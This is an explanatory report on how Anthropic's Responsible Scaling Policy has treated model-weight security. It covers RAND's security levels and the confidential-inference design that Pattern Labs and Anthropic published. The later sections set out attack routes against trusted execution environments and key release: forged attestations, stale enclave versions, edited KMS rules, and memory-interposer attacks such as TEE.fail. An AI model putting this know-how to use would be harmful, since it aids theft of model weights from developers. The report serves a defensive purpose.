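# Anthropic on Confidential Inference and Hardware Security for Model Weights

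## What has Anthropic promised about keeping its model weights secure?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written about protecting its weights from theft in two places. It makes security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since. In June 2025 it also published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a report written with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) about running models inside hardware that hides them from the machine's operator. The report is a general reference design and contains no statement that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

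### Weights and weight theft

RAND, an American policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why thieves would want the weights more than anything else a developer owns. Weights are the product of the data, research and computing power used in training, and the computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can use the model without repeating that work. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing power for inference, which means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

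A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to block certain requests about weapons and monitors use for signs of abuse, but these safeguards run on systems that Anthropic controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that someone running stolen weights elsewhere would have the persistent, unrestricted access that a long weapons project needs. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy either. By RAND's count, at least one leading model had permanently leaked by 2024, and arguably a second had too.

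Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and data sent over a network, but this does not protect weights while a model runs, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers to do its arithmetic. The weights stay decrypted in memory for as long as the model is answering requests, which for a commercial service means around the clock, and anyone with enough control of the machine can read that memory. RAND therefore looked to hardware that would decrypt weights for inference without letting the decrypted copy leave the hardware. SecurityWeek described this in June 2024 as a special application of confidential computing.

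Control of the machine matters even more because inference can involve three separate parties: the model owner, who developed the model and owns its weights; the data owner, who uses the model and owns the inputs and outputs; and the service provider, whose machines run the model. A developer with its own data centre is both model owner and service provider, but one that rents cloud servers has to put its weights on another company's machines.

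A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware hides from everything outside it, including the operating system. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement that proves to outsiders which code is running inside the TEE. A model owner can require this proof before handing over the key to the weights. Confidential inference means running a model inside TEEs to keep the weights, user data or both hidden from the other parties.

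### RAND's five levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. It then defined five security levels, ranked by the strength of attacker they should withstand:

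- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of states with strong hacking capabilities.
- SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The main difference between SL4 and SL5 is how badly a state wants the weights. An agency whose routine operations SL4 would stop might still get through if its government made one company's model a priority target, which is how Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* characterised the SL5 case. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, describes such attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

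### The ASL-3 Security Standard, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. For the third level, ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing model weights and to make theft significantly expensive for states. It also promised to pause if it could not put a level's safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment through every version up to 2.2.

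Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced detailed lists of measures with a test based on outcome. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of 14 May 2025, contains the same test and lists the attackers it covers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, internal employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against a wide range of targets. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and around ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm such attackers could already do.

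This standard was narrower than Anthropic's 2023 aim of making theft expensive for states, because it did not cover a state that specifically targeted the company. Version 2.2 also changed the wording on insiders, which was later disputed.

To pass the test Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

- Threat modelling: it had to map the likely attackers, the assets they would want and the routes they might take.
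- Security frameworks: it had to follow and where necessary extend industry standards, with access controls, protection of the supply chain, monitoring, and roughly 5–10% of employees in security or related work. RAND's study was among the guidance it undertook to follow where appropriate.
- Audits: it had to plan for independent checks, including attacks by expert testers.
- Third-party environments: it had to document how models would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems.

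If Anthropic failed to meet the standard, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network. If even that proved impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the standard was in place. Anthropic thought this would rarely be necessary. In a footnote, it added that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

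Anthropic never defined ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, in detail. It did say that the ASL-4 Security Standard was meant to protect weights against theft by state-level adversaries, and version 2.2 made that standard the minimum for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the standard, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic said in its announcement that there were more than 100 security controls. The accompanying report describes the main ones and the six routes of attack they are meant to block: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, cloud infrastructure, turning limited access into wider access, and finally copying the data out.

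Many of the controls restrict what individual people can do. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. This makes it less likely that one compromised account would be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic also requires cryptographic signatures on contributions to sensitive code and additional review of some changes to it. Security staff made up 5.2% of its employees at the time, just within its target range.

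To protect its network, Anthropic divides its systems into segments, watches for intrusions and sets decoys. Its non-binding list of plans from October 2024 included fake model weights as decoys. The control it regarded as most distinctive is a cap on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, the cap makes them slower to steal, which gives defenders more time to notice a theft. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes. As an illustration, one terabyte would take more than eleven days to pass through a link limited to one megabyte per second, compared with less than fifteen minutes over an unrestricted ten-gigabit line. In May 2025 the caps were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to reach sufficiently low limits "over time".

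The hardware measures are more modest. Anthropic buys from vetted vendors, manages its laptops' configuration, lets only approved software run on employees' devices, and controls access to its offices. These measures make it harder to reach the weights through a stolen or infected laptop, but they don't hide the weights in the memory of the server running the model.

Confidential computing appears once, in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, where a feasibility study of "confidential compute" is one of several candidate research projects from February 2026. It does not appear in version 2.2 of the policy, the current version, the activation report, or the October 2024 list of planned safeguards.

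### The rewrite of February 2026

Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." The current version, 3.4, is dated 8 July 2026. Three of its four capability thresholds relate to weight theft, and the other concerns sabotage by AI systems.

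| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft will not make catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
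| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, likely with security "roughly in line with" SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, central logging of internal AI development and other goals | The same argument even for attackers backed by leading states, likely with security "roughly in line with" SL4 |

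SL4 is not a fixed requirement, even for the industry. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies or countries inside one would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

The bottom row shows the change most clearly. In version 2.2, Anthropic required itself to have security against state-level theft before training or deploying a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. That security is now a recommendation to everyone, and Anthropic's own column lists research projects and monitoring. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals introduced in version 3.0, describes those projects in detail. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments". Its models may reach the threshold soon. In the roadmap as it stood on 19 October 2026, Anthropic considered it plausible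 that its systems would automate AI research as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite mainly to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence on the outcome. Anthropic added that its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that a single company could reach the higher security levels, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

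The appeal to RAND is weaker than it may seem, because RAND's remark is about SL5 and Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry. The impossibility of SL5 does not show that one company could not reach SL4. A better argument is the time required. According to SecurityWeek's account of the RAND study, some necessary measures, including secure inference hardware, could take up to five years to develop, which from 2024 runs well past early 2027. There is also a case that SL4 is too low. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, argued that protection against all but states' top-priority operations would be insufficient for AI that substantially speeds up research, because states would want those weights most.

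Some firm commitments remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Appendix A of the current policy covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
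- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and again delay if it must.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it will not necessarily delay.

Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the gap is deliberate. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it has shown some willingness to hold a model back. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company was using the time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking,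 and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with progress by January. Such decisions are left to Anthropic's judgement, whereas the old policy tied a pause to a standard written in advance.

Critics object that these changes turned firm commitments into aims, and the texts largely support this objection. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to delete weights or stop training if its security fell short, and version 3.4 contains no such requirement. The ASL-3 commitment also changed. Anthropic once had to show that it was highly protected. In the October 2026 roadmap, it says that it "can and will" maintain the rigour of its protections and that it hopes and expects them to remain sufficient, but that it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

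In Anthropic's defense, the old promise was weaker than it looked. The footnote on competitors already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements in roughly the circumstances it now cites, and ASL-4 had no detailed requirements to hold the company to. The new text is also more specific about how strong security ought to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary on the rewrite, welcomed that Anthropic now names SL4 outright. Outsiders can at least measure the company against that level, though Anthropic has not promised to reach it.

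## How would confidential inference keep the weights from the company that hosts them?

None of the controls that Anthropic described in May 2025 hides the weights while they are in a running server's memory, so a developer that rents servers has to trust the company that owns the servers. The design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) would reduce the need for that trust. The hosting company would still store the weights, run the machines and carry the network traffic, but its staff and software would have access to the weights only in encrypted form.

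### The 2025 report and its two aims

The report covers only inference. It leaves out training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals, as well as stored copies of the weights, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the weights' confidentiality. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on data without decrypting it, would keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but the two companies judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and the design allows this only inside a TEE.

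The design aims to hide both the user's inputs and outputs and the model's weights and architecture, but a system can do either without the other. If a user's encrypted connection ends at the service provider, which decrypts the request and passes it into the TEE, the provider can read every prompt but not the weights. A system can also protect the user's data without protecting the weights, so a promise of private AI may not cover weight theft. For example, AWS and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that customers could run Claude in their own data centres, and the protections Wheatley (2026) describes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* were for the customers' data.

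Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three situations in which a developer might want to hide its weights: renting servers from a cloud company, using smaller data centres close to users to cut delays, and installing a model on a customer's own machines. In each case, someone else physically controls the hardware.

Anthropic published a companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, alongside the report. The work was at an early stage. In its announcement, Irregular described confidential computing as an "emerging" way to secure weights and a "promising" part of a larger security system. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential inference, calls Anthropic's contribution a "high-level design". That description is fair, because the report explains what the parts must do and where they can go wrong but contains no working system or measurements.

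### How the key reaches the TEE

The program inside the TEE, which the report calls the secure enclave program, is a general-purpose loader that fetches, decrypts and runs a model. It contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained a copy could extract them. It has no network connection of its own, so all its messages pass through ordinary programs on the host machine, which the service provider controls.

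Suppose a developer wants to serve a model from a cloud company's servers. The weights would reach the TEE as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key management system (KMS), a service that holds encryption keys and decides who may use them, then encrypts the data key with a second key of its own. Cryptographers call this wrapping. It means that the KMS only has to process a short key and never the far larger weights.
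2. The developer puts the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, together with the wrapped data key. Anyone who copies them gets nothing readable.
3. The cloud company's server starts a TEE and loads the enclave program. The hardware computes hashes of the program, the operating system and the start-up process. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes.
4. The enclave program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE's memory. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the fingerprints and the public key.
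5. The enclave program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends it the attestation document and the wrapped data key.
6. The KMS checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.

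The host relays the messages in steps 5 and 6, so it could try to replace the TEE's public key with its own and receive a data key that it can read. But the hardware's signature covers the public key, so the KMS would detect the change. Resending an old attestation document would also fail, because the host lacks the matching private key. If the host altered the enclave program to leak the weights, the fingerprints would no longer match and the KMS would not release the key.

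Other companies have described similar arrangements. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* also keeps the model encrypted until the TEE passes attestation, and cites Anthropic's report for the idea that both the model's owner and the user should receive this proof. Opaque Systems, a confidential computing company, published an open standard in September 2026 for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported in October that Anthropic had since acquired Opaque.

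The developer still has to trust the service provider. The KMS accepts whatever the hardware signs, so the provider has to guarantee that nobody has stolen the signing key and that the hardware takes fingerprints correctly. On AWS, that hardware is AWS's own Nitro system, so the developer no longer has to trust every AWS administrator but does have to trust AWS's engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find it difficult to verify a provider's limits on its own staff. For AWS, they cite a review by the security company NCC Group.

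### Extending the protection to the accelerator

The steps above get the weights into a TEE, usually on the server's main processor (CPU). But large models do most of their arithmetic on AI accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate devices. The weights have to be sent to the accelerator and kept there, so the protected boundary has to include it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this.

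The first uses an accelerator with its own TEE. Such a chip decrypts the weights in private memory, switches off its debugging features and produces its own attestation. If the KMS releases the data key directly to the accelerator, one TEE is enough, and the CPU only passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. Otherwise the CPU also needs a TEE, which decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across.

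The AI developer Cohere already uses the two-TEE version in a commercial product. The company's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes an encrypted link between the CPU's TEE and the GPU. An earlier prototype, described in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) from Stanford's Hazy Research group, combined a TEE on an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The group measured less than 1% of added delay with a model of 32 billion weights and long inputs.

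The slowdown from confidential inference depends heavily on the workload. In slides from 2026, the cloud software company Nutanix put it at 0–7% for large models running steadily and 45–70% for "load-heavy" work. This would make sense if most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to the GPU. A system that keeps loading new models moves far more data over that link than a large model running steadily, which does a lot of arithmetic for each word that crosses it.

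The second approach is for accelerators without a TEE of their own, and it gives the CPU's TEE sole control of the accelerator. For example, the hardware might allow only certain CPU cores to communicate with the accelerator, or set up areas of memory that one side can only write to and the other can only read. Google's TPUs still lacked a TEE as of an October 2025 workshop, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack author elsiejang1.

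A simpler variant treats a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on a shared server, as the TEE. The accelerator attached to it is then inside the boundary by definition. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that confidential virtual machines are meant to work much like ordinary ones. However, the boundary now includes an entire operating system, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

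Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this second approach "not airtight" because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs some protections, such as memory encryption and a way to disable debugging.

Neither approach covers the links between accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of scope. They treat the accelerator as a single device attached to a single host, but they also put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that size would need at least thirteen of them, constantly exchanging data over the links between them.

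On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, confidential computing protects the GPU's memory and its connection to the CPU but not NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nutanix calls this gap "huge" for models spread over several GPUs. During normal operation these links mostly carry intermediate results rather than weights, but those results can reveal a user's data and could also help someone steal the weights. Much of a neural network consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get a result *y*, so someone who recorded enough different pairs of *x* and *y* could in principle solve for *W*. A developer of frontier models would therefore need these links protected before relying on the design.

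### Where to keep the key

The KMS can decrypt the weights for anyone its rules allow, so a thief who controls those rules doesn't need to break into the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service, in the developer's account | Easiest to set up, and may already support releasing keys only to approved TEEs | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's account, could change the rules |
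| A machine that belongs to the developer | Removes the risk that an intruder in the cloud account edits the rules | The developer must build a secure KMS, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected boundary, and no outside connection is needed | The developer must still build the KMS, and some TEEs have nowhere to store a key permanently |

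An example from the report shows the weakness of the first option. An attacker takes over a developer's administrator account on AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the key that protects them. The attacker then edits the KMS rules to grant themselves access and has the KMS decrypt the weights. The theft doesn't involve the TEE. The cloud company could do the same, since it runs the KMS. This option is convenient, but a developer whose main worry is the hosting company would gain little from it.

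Keeping the KMS on the developer's own machine deals with that problem but makes the developer responsible for some difficult engineering. For instance, if the KMS accepted a forged attestation, it would send the data key to an attacker.

Putting the KMS inside the TEE keeps the key away from both companies' staff, but some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and no confidential way to regenerate the same key after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the TEE running all the time, with the key in its encrypted memory. The developer would then have to make sure that a power cut or a routine update didn't destroy its only copy of the key.

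They recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, wherever the KMS is located. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until a TEE needs to load the weights. This should be practical for a model that stays loaded for long periods, because the enclave program needs the data key only when it starts.

### Checking the program inside the TEE

Attestation proves which program is running in the enclave, but not that the program is safe. The program has to decrypt the weights and read the user's inputs, so a few malicious lines of code could leak either. The developer wants to know that the program won't leak the weights, while the service provider and the user want to know that it won't leak the inputs.

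Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. If the developer and the service provider own the code jointly, both can check it. Users can check it only if it is open source. For a system that protects weights but not user data, joint ownership would probably be enough.

Auditing the source code isn't enough, because computers run a compiled version of it. Whoever compiles the program could add something the auditors never saw, and so could an attacker who had broken into the machine used for compiling. The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always produces exactly the same file from the same source code. One party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others build it themselves and compare. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program for the TEE.

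A reproducible build lets the developer tie the key release to the code it audited. The developer reads the source code, builds the program and computes its fingerprints. It then configures the KMS to release the data key only to a TEE whose attestation contains those fingerprints. If every step works as intended, only the audited program can decrypt the weights.

If a fully reproducible build isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source code, or use a program that a third party has built and others have checked. Either way, they should include as little outside software as possible, because a flaw in any library inside the TEE could expose the weights.

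Some of these practices are already in commercial use. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an open-source, reproducible process for building the virtual machine and registering its fingerprints, and lists Cohere itself among the parties that the customer does not have to trust. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) also describes public logs of past attestations, which auditors can consult to check what was running on a given day. Cohere notes that some of the low-level software from its hardware suppliers is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect everything.

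### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models that need SL4 or SL5, the two levels meant to withstand states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its study, the developer must be able to give three assurances:

- The TEE has protections against physical attacks.
- A key that the TEE generates and stores confidentially encrypts the weights.
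- The code inside the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload requires it.

These conditions rule out some of the more convenient versions of the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second assurance effectively requires the KMS to be inside the TEE. The seven steps above use an external KMS, so they would fall short of SL4, the level Anthropic now recommends to the industry for its most dangerous models. The first assurance is also hard to meet if the accelerator receives unencrypted weights from the CPU, because someone with access to the machine might be able to tap the connection.

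At these levels the developer may also need to hide the weights from itself. A model normally finishes training as an unencrypted file on the developer's own systems, where an insider or intruder could copy it before it reached a TEE. One solution is to secure the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the unencrypted copy, but this still leaves the weights exposed during training. A more thorough solution is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it before it leaves, so that nobody at the company ever has a readable copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not explain how to build such a system. Any later fine-tuning or research that needed the weights would also have to take place inside a TEE.

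## Which risks does the 2025 report say remain?

Even a developer that built this system correctly would rely on chips, ciphers and software from other companies, and would probably make some mistakes of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the main ways the weights could still leak. They do not rank these by likelihood, and they say the list is not a comprehensive security review.

### An attacker who controls everything but the TEE

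Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker completely controls every machine in the system, including the server that runs the TEE. The attacker, who could be an outside hacker or an employee, also controls the network and the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the other two as attackers, so the developer has to plan for a cloud company that would copy the weights if it could.

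The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose definitions the report uses, aims only to reduce a machine operator's access to a TEE until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". Whether a TEE achieves that depends on how valuable its contents are. An attack costing a million dollars would not be worthwhile for most companies' data, but a million dollars is little more than 1% of the computing cost that RAND gave for training GPT-4.

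Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into two groups. Systemic risks come from flaws in components the system relies on, such as a processor or a cipher. Introduced risks come from the people who build and run the system, and can expose the weights even if every component works perfectly. A developer can fix its own mistakes but usually has to wait for a supplier to fix a flaw in a chip.

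### Systemic risks

The processor might fail to isolate the TEE. Some attacks use side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or the areas of memory a program uses. Encryption doesn't remove all of these. MIRI points out that an observer can still see the pattern of access to encrypted memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel. Someone with physical access to the machine could also try a cold boot attack, which recovers data that lingers in memory chips after a restart.

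A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, could also let an attacker break into the TEE from a neighbouring virtual machine or forge an attestation. A flaw in the accelerator might let the CPU read private memory, switch debugging back on, or load a second program that reads the first program's data.

An attacker could also plant any of these flaws by altering a supplier's source code or tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre. Attestation offers little protection against this because it proves that a machine matches what the supplier approved, and a backdoor inside an approved component would pass.

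The system also depends on cryptography at almost every step. A mathematical advance, much more computing power or a quantum computer could break the algorithms that encrypt the weights or sign the attestations. Engineers can also misuse sound algorithms. If a KMS checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still pass attestation. If a signature relies on a weak hash function, an attacker may be able to forge it. For example, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode, their lowest-level instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode beneath AMD's confidential virtual machines.

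Finally, someone might steal the key that signs attestations. The thief could then write an attestation with the approved fingerprints and receive the data key without running a TEE.

### Introduced risks

The simplest mistake in the inference service is to leave debug mode available. Engineers use this mode to watch a program as it runs, so if the KMS releases the data key to a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can start such a TEE and watch it decrypt the weights. The developer could also forget to switch on the accelerator's memory protections.

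Bugs in the enclave program are harder to avoid. All its messages pass through the host, which the attacker is assumed to control, so the attacker could exploit a bug in any code that reads them. This includes routine code for looking up network addresses or opening encrypted connections. For instance, if the program fails to check the KMS's certificate, the attacker can impersonate the KMS and manipulate the exchange.

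The KMS is also a weak point. In the example of the stolen AWS administrator account, the thief edited the KMS rules and decrypted the weights without touching the TEE. The developer could have prevented this by running the KMS either on its own machine outside the AWS account or inside the TEE with the rules fixed in the audited program. A developer that kept the cloud company's KMS could require two people to approve any rule change, which would stop a thief with one stolen account but not the cloud company.

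The KMS's rules can be correct when written but become unsafe later. Suppose a developer finds a serious bug in its enclave program and releases a new version, but the KMS still accepts the old version's fingerprints. An attacker who controls the host can start the old program, pass attestation without forging anything, and use the bug to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent it, the developer has to remove the old fingerprints from the KMS as well as fix the bug.

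They also warn against encrypting too much data with one key, which is easier to do with weights than with most files. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes. AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, has a maximum message length. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, cites the limit in the standard from NIST, the US standards agency:

2³⁹ − 256 bits = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes ≈ 68.7 billion bytes (64 GiB)

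The developer needs at least 30 separate encryptions for a 2 TB file, because AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB in one message. That limit comes from the 32-bit counter that AES-GCM uses to number a message's 16-byte blocks. If the counter ran out and started again, AES-GCM would mask two parts of the file with the same stream of bits, and an attacker could compare them to learn about the weights. Splitting the file prevents this, but each piece encrypted under the same key needs a different starting value, because repeating one would also reuse the stream.

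An attacker could insert malicious code in the build environment, while the enclave program is being written or compiled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that some tools for building Intel enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could replace them. A reproducible build would not reveal malicious code in the source, because every party would compile the same code, so the audit has to catch it.

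### Attacks on TEEs since 2025

Researchers have since shown that some of the systemic risks are cheaper to exploit than many people assumed. In September 2025 KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM, an attack developed with the University of Birmingham. An attacker places a small circuit board, which costs less than €50, between a server's processor and its memory. The team extracted protected data from servers with Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. The attack requires brief physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff might have, and leaves no trace.

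*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attack, first made public in October 2025. It works on servers with DDR5, a newer generation of memory, and affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Besides physical access, the attacker needs control of the server's operating system, which the 2025 report's threat model already assumes.

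The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false attestations on any computer. They also ran work with no TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation for confidential GPUs by presenting proof from a different machine's GPU.

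This combines two risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list separately, physical attack and theft of attestation keys. It would also defeat the key release at the centre of their design. A KMS that accepted any valid Intel attestation could send the data key to an ordinary program. A key from another Intel machine might be enough to forge the attestation, so the thief wouldn't necessarily need access to the developer's servers. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

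Moving the KMS into the TEE might not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted private keys directly from programs inside TEEs, including one on an AMD machine with its newest protection switched on. They did not demonstrate stealing a key for encrypted weights, but such a key would sit in the same kind of memory. Their experiments covered Intel and AMD processors and did not show whether AWS's Nitro system has a similar weakness.

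The manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks. AMD responded to the Battering RAM team in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stating in both that it plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats the attack as out of scope. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* documentation excludes physical attacks, side channels, bugs in the inference code and a compromised administrator of the key release.

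RAND's first condition for using a TEE at SL4 or SL5 is protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their server TEEs do not provide it. The developer would therefore have to rely on locks, guards and staff checks at the data centre, which the cloud company provides when the developer rents servers. Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers expect the operator to keep the hardware physically secure, even though many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

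The equipment is now cheap enough that its price is no longer a serious obstacle, but an attacker still has to get into a guarded building and work on the right server. The Consortium's economic test therefore now depends mainly on how hard it is to reach the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

Guards would not have helped against Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware covered in 2026. It exploits a flaw in how AMD's server chips route memory traffic during start-up. A malicious cloud host can use it to gain full access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. The researchers reported a 100% success rate without physical access. TEEs are supposed to prevent attacks by the host's own software, so Fabricked represents a more direct failure of the technology than TEE.fail.

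### Harvest now, decrypt later

Stealing encrypted weights can be worthwhile even if the thief cannot read them yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores the encrypted file until someone breaks into the KMS or breaks the encryption. Most models lose commercial value during the wait because better ones appear, but the delay does less to reduce the danger of a model that can help someone build a weapon.

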